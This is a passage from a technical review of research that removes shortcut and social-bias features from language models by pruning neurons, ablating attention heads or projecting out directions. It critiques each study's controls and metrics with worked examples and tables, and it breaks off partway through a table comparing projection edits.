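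Their method starts with ten example questions. For each neuron, it applies integrated gradients to the weights *w* that control the neuron's activity, with zero as the baseline and *M*, the score of the model's top answer, as the output:

*w* · ∫₀¹ ∂*M*(α*w*)/∂*w* dα.

A high score means removing the neuron alone would make the model less confident in its answer, whether right or wrong.

The method then sets the highest-scoring neurons in one layer to zero. It tries eight shares of neurons, from 5% to 40%, in every layer, which makes 256 combinations in a 32-layer model, and keeps the one with the best accuracy on the ten examples. Computing the scores requires no labels, but choosing the most accurate combination requires the right answers, although Ali and colleagues say their method needs no labels.

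They tested each edit on the task they had chosen it for. The tasks were to judge the relation between two sentences (XNLI), answer MMLU questions, classify a sentence's sentiment into two (SST2) or five (SST5) categories, answer yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and pick the likelier cause or effect of an event (Balanced COPA). The table gives accuracy in percent before and after pruning.

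| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 59.3 → 61.0 | 66.7 → 69.6 | 65.7 → 70.5 |
| MMLU | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.7 → 62.7 | 70.2 → 74.6 |
| SST2 | 88.9 → 92.1 | 88.0 → 92.4 | 87.6 → 90.4 |
| SST5 | 48.8 → 50.7 | 45.7 → 48.2 | 42.5 → 52.9 |
| BoolQ | 75.2 → 82.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| Balanced COPA | 88.8 → 95.2 | 93.2 → 95.4 | 96.8 → 97.4 |

All 18 results improved. Although only ten examples were used to choose among 256 combinations, the gains held up on test questions that had played no part in the choice. Across five random samples of ten examples, Llama averaged 82.9% on BoolQ, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points.

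Llama's accuracy curve rose quickly and then stayed fairly flat. On BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with 10% of the layer's neurons removed, peaked at 82.3% with 35% removed, and dropped below 80% at 40%. On SST2, it peaked with 25% removed. Removing 35% of a layer zeroes about 5,000 neurons, or 1.1% of all the neurons in the model. Zhu and colleagues patched a similar number.

Random pruning usually had almost no effect. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, accuracy matched the unedited model's to two decimal places, although in the older Llama-2-7B, accuracy on Balanced COPA fell from 70.8% to 66.0%. These results show that the choice of neurons matters, but Ali and colleagues do not say whether they also searched for the best layer and share of neurons when pruning at random. If they did not, their method had an advantage that the random control lacked.

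It is also unclear whether the removed neurons carried a shortcut, because there were no conflicting examples to test this. If a model answers "yes" too often, removing neurons that favour "yes" can raise accuracy without improving its understanding of the passage. Measuring accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would show whether this happened. On BoolQ, the method worked best when Ali and colleagues chose the neurons from questions the model already answered correctly, reaching 85.3%, compared with 79.8% for questions it got wrong. They suggest that confident correct answers reveal spurious patterns more clearly. But the neurons had helped produce those correct answers, so some may well carry valid knowledge too.

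Ali and colleagues do not report how a model pruned for one task performs on the others. A general test may not reveal losses on those tasks. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* zeroed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most to school mathematics, performance on a separate arithmetic test fell by 60.2%, while general performance fell by 1.0%.

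Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a pruned model that no longer produced the right date for explorers' discovery of the Azores, but still picked it from a list.

### Answers corrected and answers lost

Even on the tested task, a gain in accuracy doesn't mean that the model has kept all its correct answers. The net change in accuracy is

(answers corrected − answers lost) / number of questions,

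as *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) sets out for models that work with pictures and text. An answer is corrected if it was wrong before the edit and right afterwards, and lost if the reverse happens. The following invented example has 1,000 questions, of which the unedited model answers 700 correctly.

| Neurons removed | Corrected | Lost | Accuracy | Original correct answers kept |
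|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 45 | 20 | 72.5% | 97.1% |
| 500 | 75 | 70 | 70.5% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 140 | 65.0% | 80.0% |

With 500 neurons removed, accuracy is still half a point higher than at the start, but the model has lost a tenth of its original correct answers. The damage has therefore begun by 500 neurons, though it isn't visible in the accuracy column alone. A user may care only about accuracy, but judging whether the removed neurons carried valid knowledge requires counting the lost answers.

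The BoolQ result for Llama doesn't show how many correct answers the edit lost. A gain of 7.16 points on about 3,270 questions is a net gain of about 234 answers. The edit may have corrected 234 and lost none, or corrected 400 and lost 166. In a task with two possible answers, every wrong answer that changes becomes right, so even an edit that only disrupts the model will correct some.

Research on compressing networks has found the same problem. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reported that overall accuracy doesn't show which examples a pruned image classifier gets wrong, and that the examples most affected by pruning are also harder for people. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that the share of changed answers rose steadily as more of a language model was pruned, even while accuracy stayed nearly the same.

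Counting correct answers misses damage that has not yet changed an answer, and it cannot show further damage once every answer is wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore uses the probability the model gives to the right answer. GPT-2 small got every problem wrong in an arithmetic test, but this probability could still rise or fall.

### Attention heads in a code model

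In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) counted the answers corrected and lost as they removed attention heads from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The models filled ten kinds of gap in Java programs. For each kind, the researchers grouped every head's attention patterns into clusters and trained a classifier to predict from the clusters whether the model would fill the gap correctly. They computed SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs. A high positive value means that a head's patterns are associated with correct answers, and a strongly negative value means they are associated with wrong ones.

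They zeroed heads from either end of this ranking, up to 800 where enough were available. They tested each edit on 1,000 gaps the model had originally filled correctly and 1,000 it had not.

Zeroing a few heads with extreme values increased the number of correct answers. The largest net gain was 271 answers, for predicting the end of a line with the 15-billion-parameter model. For completing text strings, the largest was 112, with the 3-billion-parameter model. But zeroing too many heads made all the originally correct answers wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. The table shows roughly how many heads this took.

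| Model | Heads in the model | Task | Positive heads removed | Negative heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 720 | Text string | 200 | 100 |
| 3B | 720 | End of line | 400 | 200 |
| 7B | 1,152 | Text string | 200 | 200 |
| 7B | 1,152 | End of line | 400 | 400 |

In the 3B model, removing heads with negative SHAP values caused a collapse twice as early as removing heads with positive values, which suggests that the negative heads do more than cause errors. Removing a few heads from either end of the ranking also raised accuracy. SHAP values show which heads help an outside classifier predict errors, and the model may still need those heads for correct answers.

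Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits in the model compete to produce the answer. Removing a few heads would settle the competition, and the collapse would come when the last working circuit fails. They say this needs more research.

Katzy and colleagues' headline figure of 13.6% is their best net gain, 271 of 2,000 answers. It depends on the model having originally answered half of the test set correctly. An edit that corrects 35% of the wrong answers and loses 8% of the right ones would correct 350 answers and lose 80 on this test set, for a net gain of 270. If the model had originally been right on 1,800 of the 2,000 gaps, the same edit would correct 70 and lose 144, for a net loss of 74. The figure also comes from the best of many combinations of task, model and number of heads, and they do not report checking it on separate examples.

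The controls for the heads are more informative than those for the neuron curves. Zeroing equal numbers of random heads, or of heads with values near zero, lowered accuracy gradually. The sudden collapse therefore depends on which heads are removed as well as how many. This is consistent with many high-scoring heads being important for correct answers, even though removing the first few does more good than harm.

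In other models, the number of heads removed can still account for most of the damage. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tested a model with 1,920 heads on mathematics problems, removing either heads that it linked to reasoning or other heads picked at random. Accuracy started at 64.1% and did not change significantly with 128 heads removed. With 512 removed, it was 28% for the heads linked to reasoning and 37% for the random ones. Removing random heads thus lowered accuracy by about 27 points, and removing the heads linked to reasoning lowered it by only nine more.

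A single random set may be unrepresentative. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a more careful procedure that removes the top-ranked heads one at a time until half are gone and compares each step with the average of five random selections. Counting corrected and lost answers separately at each step would show where an edit starts to lose more correct answers than random removal does.

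## Social bias: what suppressing neurons costs in different models

A stereotype works as a shortcut when a language model uses a person's demographic group to answer a question on which the group carries no information. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests for this with two versions of each question. In an example from *I CAN Debias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Daniel and Susan both face hard mathematics questions in an interview, and the model has to say who is good at mathematics. The ambiguous version gives no further details, so the right answer is "can't answer". In the other version, Daniel gets every question wrong and Susan does well. This version is a conflicting example in the usual sense, because the stereotype points to Daniel but the right answer is Susan. The ambiguous version has no counterpart among the cow photographs, because neither person is the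 right answer.

The comparison with grass and cows has limits. A sentence such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" has no correct label, and a stereotype may help a model predict what people write. Demographic facts can also be valid evidence. A patient's age or sex often matters to a diagnosis, so *MedQA-MM* (2026), which audits medical multiple-choice questions for shortcuts, judges clinical relevance separately. Some stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups, as *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) explains, but even an accurate average is weak evidence about an individual. Removing a stereotype can therefore mean making the model answer correctly, decline to answer or treat two groups alike.

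### Integrated gap gradients

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for the neurons behind stereotypes in three models, using four languages and seven kinds of bias. They took pairs of sentences such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men, and asked the model to fill in the word that differs. The gap

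*G* = P("women") − P("men")

measures how strongly the model prefers the stereotyped version.

Their scoring method, integrated gap gradients, comes from *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) and applies integrated gradients to this gap, with 20 steps between zero and the neuron's activation *a*:

score = *a* × (1/20) Σ ∂*G*/∂*a*.

The score is signed, so neurons that push towards the stereotype rank highest. The version in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute gap, so neurons that strengthen the opposite preference can also rank high.

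A neuron can score highly without favouring either group. Suppose it only helps the model give a one-word answer, raising the probability of "women" from 0.02 to 0.60 and of "men" from 0.01 to 0.30. The ratio stays at two to one, but the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.30. Such neurons might explain why the lists for different kinds of bias shared 11% to 81% of their neurons, when two random lists of 500 would share about 0.1%. Gamboa and colleagues instead take the overlap as a sign that gender, nationality and social class are central to how models represent bias.

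They set the 500 highest-scoring neurons to zero, between 0.11% and 0.14% of each model's feed-forward neurons. To measure bias, they used ambiguous BBQ questions. If a model gives *B* stereotyped answers and *A* answers that name the other person, out of *N* questions, the BBQ score simplifies to

(*B* − *A*)/*N*.

They averaged this score over the 150 stereotypes that each model showed most strongly before the edit, giving stronger stereotypes more weight. To measure the loss in correct answers, they used 1,799 general questions. The Chinese, Filipino and German questions came from INCLUDE and the English ones from Global MMLU Lite.

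| Model | Bias before | Bias after | General accuracy before | General accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | 40.97% | 39.46% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.07% | 52.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.47% | 43.18% |

### Why the same edit costs more in one model

Accuracy fell by 1.5 points in Olmo, 4.4 in Gemma and 10.3 in Llama. Gamboa and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability are most closely linked in Llama and least in Olmo. The loss in one model is a poor guide to the loss in another, but the ranking depends on how the loss is scaled. These questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Llama lost 36% of its margin over guessing, Gemma 14% and Olmo 9%. For every 0.1 drop in the bias score, however, Gemma lost 3.4 points of accuracy, Llama 2.6 and Olmo 1.5. Llama may have lost more than Gemma because the edit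 changed it more, not because more of its neurons are shared between bias and general ability.

Olmo is lowest on both measures. But its loss is only about 27 questions, which could be chance if the edit switched 200 or more answers between right and wrong.

Damage to the model may also account for part of the fall in Llama's bias score. A model that picked answers at random would name both people equally often and score zero, and the edited Llama scored 0.00 in Filipino and −0.01 in German. Choosing the 150 strongest stereotypes also makes a fall more likely, because almost any disturbance tends to make extreme scores less extreme. Accuracy on the BBQ questions that contain the answer would show whether the model still understood them, but Gamboa and colleagues report only bias scores for BBQ.

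A lower score on general questions also doesn't prove that the bias neurons held valid knowledge, because zeroing 500 other neurons might have lowered it just as much. Most of Llama's bias neurons are in its last two layers. If all 500 were there, the edit would remove 1.7% of the neurons in those layers, compared with 0.11% of those in the whole model. A fair control would zero random sets of neurons matched by layer and activity. If this also lowered Llama's score by ten points, the original loss would be no evidence that biased and valid features share neurons. If it lowered the score by one point, something about the selected neurons would explain the other nine, although that could still be their role in producing an answer in the required form.

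Gamboa and colleagues did not test random sets of neurons, but they did try a second selection method, which picks neurons active mainly on one kind of biased text. Zeroing those neurons reduced bias by only 1% to 20%, compared with 22% to 85% for neurons chosen by integrated gap gradients, so the choice of neurons matters for bias. They don't report general accuracy after zeroing the second set, which would have served as a partial control for the loss of accuracy.

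Zhang and colleagues show why such controls are needed. They looked for neurons that help a model avoid stereotypes, treating single columns of the attention matrices as neurons. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions from 66.6% to 2.3%, while zeroing random sets with the same distribution over layers and matrices lowered it to 59.9%. The selected neurons therefore mattered far more than their number would suggest, but removing random neurons can also reduce accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy on questions about nationality from 74% to 50% and left accuracy on those about disability unchanged.

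### Five neurons with opposing effects

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, zeroed at most 40 neurons. They compared prompts that differ in a single attribute, such as "man" or "woman" in a sentence about someone approaching a police officer, and scored each neuron by

BiasScore = average of |*a*₁ − *a*₂|,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are its mean activations on the two prompts. The score shows that a neuron carries the attribute, but not whether the neuron affects the answer or in which direction.

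Martra and colleagues zeroed the five neurons with the highest scores for race in Llama-3.2-1B. In one continuation, about a police officer approaching a Black man at night, the officer threatened to shoot the man before the edit and only wanted to search him after it. In another, about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood, the same edit introduced neighbours who hated the family for not being white. They picked these examples to show the range of effects. Because the model always chose the likeliest next word, a tiny change in one word's score could change all the text that followed, so two continuations are weak evidence about whether the edit generally makes the output more or less biased.

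The BBQ scores for religion also moved both ways. Positive scores mean that stereotyped answers predominate.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Questions with the answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

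Martra and colleagues conclude that these neurons regulate how the model expresses demographic attributes rather than storing the bias, with some amplifying a bias and others suppressing it. In six of eight experiments on the 1B model, the overall scores for the two types of question moved in opposite directions. If the neurons stored the bias, zeroing them should lower both scores. Zeroing only the neuron with the highest score for religion changed the overall scores by 0.12 and −0.07 points, which they attribute to other neurons compensating.

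Ranking neurons without regard to the sign of their contributions is enough to produce such reversals. Suppose the three highest-ranked neurons contribute +0.5, −0.8 and +0.6 to the model's preference for a stereotype. Compared with the original model, zeroing the first neuron lowers the preference by 0.5, zeroing the first two raises it by 0.3, and zeroing all three lowers it by 0.3. This would happen whether the neurons regulate a bias or store associations for and against it.

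Sharing alone can also explain why the same neuron has opposite effects on two prompts. Activations in these models can be positive or negative, so a neuron that responds to several things may push towards a stereotype in one sentence and away from it in another without having a regulating role. Suppressing the single neuron for religion may have changed little because that neuron represents religion but has little influence on the answer, in which case there was nothing to compensate for.

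*Fairness Pruning* cites cleaner results from *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026), which scored neurons by whether they push towards the stereotyped answer. It found one to three neurons for each stereotyped association, and zeroing them made the models less confident on biased prompts while hardly affecting control prompts. The difference between the two papers' results supports the view that the unsigned score mixes opposing neurons, but it does not show that any of those neurons are regulators.

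Noise could account for much of the rest. The religion questions include 600 ambiguous ones, so a score of 5.33% is a surplus of 32 stereotyped answers. Zeroing five neurons reduced the surplus to 22, which requires only five answers to switch from one person to the other. If each of the eight experiments were a coin toss, six or more would show opposite movements 14% of the time. The 3B model's surplus fell from 36 to 9, which is harder to attribute to noise. But if the edit had switched about 50 answers at random, a change this large would still occur about one time in twenty, and this was the most pronounced result from 20 edits. Martra and colleagues report no error bars and no results for random sets of neurons.

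General ability hardly changed. Four edits of the 1B model, with five or 20 neurons zeroed, kept between 97.9% and 101.3% of the original scores on five benchmarks, with an average of 99.5%. These percentages can understate losses when the original score is close to chance. The 1B model scored 32.0% on MMLU, so a model that only guessed would still keep 78% of that score. HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, is more informative because the original model scored 64.2%. The edited models kept at least 99.8% of their original HellaSwag score in English. Perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly after all four edits, at most from 11.99 to 12.12.

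Martra and colleagues take this as evidence that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. But zeroing 20 of the model's 131,072 feed-forward neurons might barely affect general ability whichever neurons were chosen, and the edits did not reliably reduce bias. The small loss of ability therefore doesn't show that removing the bias would do little harm.

### Training an edit to preserve other abilities

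Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, changed weights instead of zeroing neurons. They trained small "editor" networks to calculate changes to the output weights of feed-forward layers near the end of a model. Each training example has three sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and a meaningless one with "fish". The editors learn to minimise

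*D*(*P*ₛ, *P*ₐ) + *D*(*P*ₐ, *P*ₛ) + λ*D*(*Q*, *Q*′).

*P*ₛ and *P*ₐ are the edited model's probabilities for the stereotyped and opposite sentences. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. *Q* and *Q*′ are the probabilities for the meaningless sentence before and after the edit. The last term is the retention loss, weighted by λ.

Without a retention loss, an edit can make the two sentences equally likely by making the model treat all sentences as nearly equally likely. The retention loss discourages this by penalising any change in the likelihood of the meaningless sentence. Neurons can still serve both purposes, because the edit can change how their outputs combine, as refitting did in the image classifiers.

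Xu and colleagues tested the result with two scores. The stereotype score is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, and its ideal value is 50%. The language-modelling score is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. The table gives the results for gender.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score |
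|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | None | 65.6% | 93.4% |
| | Without retention loss | 52.6% | 41.0% |
| | With retention loss | 49.4% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-2B | None | 69.3% | 94.6% |
| | Without retention loss | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| | With retention loss | 48.6% | 89.8% |

Without the retention loss, GPT-2 appeared almost unbiased but ranked the meaningless sentence higher in most comparisons. The retention loss prevented most but not all of the damage. In Llama-3-8B, editing for gender lowered the stereotype score from 72.3% to 49.2% and the language-modelling score by 13.4 points. Editing for race and religion lowered the language-modelling score by 11.8 and 10.0 points, respectively. In Mistral-7B, the gender, race and religion edits lowered it by 8.8, 8.6 and 0.03 points. Xu and colleagues describe the impact on language modelling as little to none, which fits the Llama results poorly.

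Performance on general tasks fell less. Averaged over six edits, Llama's accuracy fell by 4.8 points on BoolQ, 1.9 on the science questions of OpenBookQA and 0.1 on COPA, a test of cause and effect. None of the other three models lost more than 1.4 points on any of these. The retention loss directly protects only the meaningless sentences, so the edits could have done more damage to knowledge that resembles neither those sentences nor the three benchmarks.

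An older method, SentenceDebias, lowered Llama's language modelling score by only 0.2 points, but it reduced the gender stereotype score only to 68.6%. Comparing how much two edits harm a model is informative only if they remove a similar amount of bias.

Xu and colleagues also found that changing the first layers harmed language modelling more than changing the last ones, especially in Mistral and Llama. They suggest that early layers handle syntax and common word associations, which later layers build on. The attention heads whose removal made BERT get conflicting sentence pairs wrong were also in early layers. Editing late layers can still do harm, though. In the experiment by Gamboa and colleagues, Llama lost ten points even though most of the zeroed neurons were in its last two layers.

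## Irrelevant facts in mathematics problems: removing one direction from a neuron

Zeroing a neuron deletes everything it writes to the residual stream. A narrower edit changes the neuron's output weights to remove only one chosen direction from what it writes. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this edit to language models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The shortcut was to use every stated fact in the solution. This usually helps, because most mathematics problems mention only relevant facts. It fails when, for example, a problem about the price of twelve pencils also mentions that three of them are blue.

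### Two directions from twenty pairs

Fu and colleagues made a second version of each problem by adding an irrelevant fact that leaves the answer unchanged. For each model, they looked for problems that it solved without the added fact but got wrong with it. They took 20 such pairs from Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and computed two directions in every layer.

To compute the token-level direction, the method runs the model twice on the same reasoning text, once after the original problem and once after the altered one. It finds the positions where the model's next-word predictions differ most and averages the activation differences at those positions. Because the reasoning text is identical, only the added fact can cause a difference.

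For the sequence-level direction, the model solves the two versions separately, and the method averages the activations over each solution and subtracts one average from the other. This comparison is less controlled because, in every pair, the solution to the original problem is right and the other is wrong. The direction therefore also reflects other differences between right and wrong solutions, such as their length.

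Both directions give less weight to dimensions in which the difference varied a lot between pairs. Twenty pairs were enough to compute fairly stable directions. Depending on the model, directions computed from separate sets of pairs had average cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.91 at the token level and 0.86 to 0.96 at the sequence level.

Fu and colleagues interpreted the directions by listing the words that each one makes more likely. The token-level lists included "also", "given", "additionally" and "mention", which suggests that the direction represents taking up a further condition. But "given" introduces relevant conditions too, so the token-level direction may also carry information that the model needs. The sequence-level lists were mostly meaningless fragments.

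### Editing the output weights

The method scores each neuron or attention head by how much it writes along the direction *d*, averaged over the reasoning text. It then edits the highest-scoring units by replacing their output weights *W* with

*W*′ = (*I* − *dd*ᵀ)*W*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *d* has length 1. For a neuron with output weight vector *w*, this means

*w*′ = *w* − (*d* · *w*)*d*.

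If *w* = (2, −1, 0) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then *d* · *w* is 0.4 and *w*′ is (1.76, −1.32, 0). At an activation of 3, the edit removes (0.72, 0.96, 0) from the stream, while zeroing the neuron would remove (6, −3, 0).

The edited neuron still responds to the same inputs, and its output still lies along a single line. If a relevant and an irrelevant condition activate it equally, both lose the same part of its output. The edit therefore helps only if later layers get the shortcut mainly from *d* and the valid information from other directions. In an attention head, the edit can remove one feature and preserve another if they lie in different directions. In the two-neuron network, each neuron adds to a single output number, so removing its only direction would be the same as setting the neuron to zero.

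The score also measures a neuron's total contribution along *d* rather than the change caused by the irrelevant fact. A neuron that always writes the same large amount along *d* would rank highly even if the fact had no effect on it. Editing that neuron would shift the residual stream for every problem.

Fu and colleagues used 100 calibration problems to decide how many units to edit. They removed the token-level direction from the top quarter of the neurons with positive scores, and the sequence-level direction from all heads with positive scores. In Qwen3-4B, that meant editing 824 heads, about 70% of the total. Zeroing that many heads would probably be disastrous, since the code models that Katzy and colleagues tested collapsed after losing far fewer.

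### Gains and losses

Four of the five models were smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the fifth was Qwen3-4B. The test problems came from Math500, GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics), Gaokao-Math (Chinese entrance examinations), and the American competitions AMC and AIME. The table gives average accuracy over these five benchmarks.

| Model | With irrelevant fact, before | After | Without it, before | After |
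|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 34.5% | 51.9% | 48.6% | 52.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56.0% | 65.5% | 65.1% | 68.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 46.1% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 66.4% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.6% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 74.0% |
| Average | 53.7% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 67.2% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on problems with the irrelevant fact and 2 points on problems without it. With the fact, accuracy rose in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, although the directions came from Math500 alone. Without the fact, it rose in 18, stayed the same in one and fell in six.

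Some losses were substantial. R1-Llama-8B fell from 73.5% to 71.3% on the original GSM-Symbolic problems, or 22 fewer correct answers out of 1,000. Qwen3-4B fell from 54.4% to 40.0% on the original AIME problems, or 13 fewer out of 90. The neuron edits seem to be responsible in both cases. Editing only the neurons gave 70.2% and 41.1%, whereas editing only the heads gave 74.5% and 51.1%.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the neuron edit alone raised accuracy by 9.7 points with the irrelevant fact and 0.2 points without it. The head edit alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points with the fact and 2.7 without it. The neuron edit countered the shortcut more effectively but barely improved accuracy on ordinary problems, perhaps because it also removed some valid information.

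The next table shows how the five models' average results on the 100 calibration problems vary as the edit changes more neurons.

| Share of positive-scoring neurons edited | Without irrelevant fact | With irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 85.4% | 70.4% |
| 0.05% | 85.4% | 69.2% |
| 0.25% | 82.2% | 74.2% |
| 1% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| 5% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| 25% | 83.8% | 82.8% |
| 100% | 82.0% | 81.6% |

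Accuracy on problems with the irrelevant fact rose until the edit removed the direction from a quarter of these neurons. Accuracy on the original problems fell by about four points as the share of neurons edited grew from 5% to 100%, though the dip at 0.25% shows that these figures fluctuate by several points. The loss is small for an edit that changes every neuron with a positive score.

Fu and colleagues did not test whether removing a direction does less harm than zeroing the neurons. They compared their edit with adding a fixed vector to the activations, two other ways of editing weights, and four ways of shortening the reasoning. They did not zero the same neurons or remove random directions from them. It therefore remains unproved that these neurons carry valid information that zeroing would destroy, or that this particular direction matters. A fair comparison would zero enough neurons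 to match the edit's gain on problems with irrelevant facts, then measure the loss on the original problems.

### Shorter reasoning and ignored facts

Part of the gain from SWEET has little to do with how the models use the added fact. The models could write at most 16,384 tokens, and an irrelevant fact often made them reason at length and repeat themselves. Budget forcing, one of the comparison methods, stops the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and prompts the model for an answer. Without editing any units, it raised accuracy with the irrelevant fact from 53.7% to 62.4%, almost three quarters of the gain from SWEET. SWEET was still about three points more accurate, but Fu and colleagues had calibrated SWEET and used fixed settings for budget forcing.

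The wording of the solutions is separate evidence that the neuron edit makes models use the irrelevant fact less. Before the edit, 64% of solutions repeated some of the fact's wording, and afterwards 14% did. The head edit left this share at 64%.

Fu and colleagues added only facts that leave the answer unchanged, so a model that ignored every added fact would do well in this experiment. Adding facts that change the answer would test whether the edited models still use relevant conditions. The edited models' accuracy on the original problems suggests that they mostly do, since those problems also state conditions needed for the solution.

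### What a projection takes from the valid feature

Removing a direction also removes part of every feature whose direction is not at right angles to it. Suppose the stream contains

*x* = *v* × *p* + *s* × *d*,

where *v* is the valid feature, *s* is the shortcut, and *p* and *d* are their directions, each of length 1. The cosine between the directions is *c*. As in the two-neuron network, the output is *v* + 1.2*s* plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

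The edit measures how much of *d* is present by computing *d* · *x*, which equals *s* + *cv*. It therefore mistakes a share *c* of the valid feature for the shortcut. Subtracting (*s* + *cv*)*d* removes *s* completely, but it also subtracts 1.2*cv* from the output, which becomes

(1 − 1.2*c*)*v*.

| Cosine *c* | Remaining weight of *v* | Accuracy in every group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 97.7% |
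| 0.25 | 0.70 | 91.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 78.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 57.9% |
| 0.9 | −0.08 | 43.6% |

At a cosine of 0.5, the valid feature keeps a weight of only 0.4. Above a cosine of about 0.83, the network gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. A negative cosine would increase the weight, so a projection can also strengthen the valid feature by accident. Cosines near 0.5 may well occur in practice, judging by the directions that Bertolazzi and colleagues computed for validity and plausibility.

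If the experimenter knows *p* as well, an oblique projection avoids the loss. It still subtracts a multiple of *d*, but it measures the shortcut with a different vector,

*k* = (*d* − *cp*)/(1 − *c*²).

The vector *k* satisfies *k* · *p* = 0 and *k* · *d* = 1, so *k* · *x* is exactly *s*. Subtracting *s* × *d* leaves *v* × *p* intact, and accuracy is 97.7% in every group regardless of the cosine. The corresponding weight edit is *W*′ = (*I* − *dk*ᵀ)*W*.

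The measurement becomes less reliable as the two directions get closer. The length of *k* is 1/√(1 − *c*²), which is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5 and 2.29 at 0.9. The edit magnifies anything else in the stream that lies along *k* by this factor. At a cosine of 1, no such vector exists, because the network represents both features along the same line.

SWEET uses the ordinary projection, and Fu and colleagues do not measure the angle between the directions they remove and those the models need for valid reasoning. A large cosine between them could explain the losses on AIME and GSM-Symbolic, but so could a shift along *d* that affects every problem.

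### When the estimated direction contains the valid feature

So far, *d* has been the true direction of the shortcut. In practice, researchers often train a probe to predict the shortcut and remove the direction the probe relies on. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that such a probe can use the valid feature even when the shortcut's own neurons are enough to predict the shortcut perfectly.

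For example, suppose one neuron carries *v* and another carries the amount of grass, which is 1 or −1 on aligned photographs and 3 or −3 on conflicting ones. A probe that uses only the grass neuron identifies every photograph with grass, and the closest photographs lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that adds the two neurons is also always right, but the closest photographs lie at a distance of 1.41. Training that maximises this distance therefore produces the probe that adds the neurons.

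Removing the direction of the sum turns a cow on grass from (1, 1) into (0, 0). A classifier that uses only the cow neuron was always right before the removal, but now does no better than chance on aligned photographs. If the experimenter trains another probe on what remains and removes its direction too, nothing is left.

Kumar and colleagues tested this repeated removal on three text tasks and an artificial one. As the correlation between the task and the shortcut increased, the method removed more of the valid information, until the classifier was no more accurate than chance. When a classifier had not been using the shortcut, removal either made it less accurate or caused it to start using the shortcut. A fall in accuracy after removal is therefore not evidence that the network relied on the shortcut.

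*LEACE* (2023) replaces the probe with a formula. It makes the smallest change to the activations after which no linear classifier can predict the shortcut. This is equivalent to requiring that the edited activations have zero covariance with the shortcut. When the shortcut label is available for each example, the edited activation is

*x*′ = *x* − Cov(*x*, *s*)/Var(*s*) × (*s* − mean of *s*),

which is what remains after predicting the activation from the shortcut.

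To keep this guarantee when the two features are correlated, LEACE has to remove most of the valid feature as well, because a linear classifier could otherwise usually guess the grass from the cow. In the example, the correlation between *v* and *s* is 0.9, Cov(*x*, *s*) is 0.9*p* + *d*, and the edited activation is (*v* − 0.9*s*)*p*, which leaves only a tenth of the valid signal on aligned photographs.

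Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second requirement that the edit leave the covariance between the activations and the correct label, Cov(*x*, *v*), unchanged. Their method, SPLICE, is also an oblique projection and removes the same direction as LEACE. The table compares the edits for directions with a cosine of 0.5.

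| Edit | Output before noise | Aligned | Conflicting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *v* + 1.2*s* | 100% | 34.5% | 96.7% |
| Ordinary projection | 0.4*v* | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
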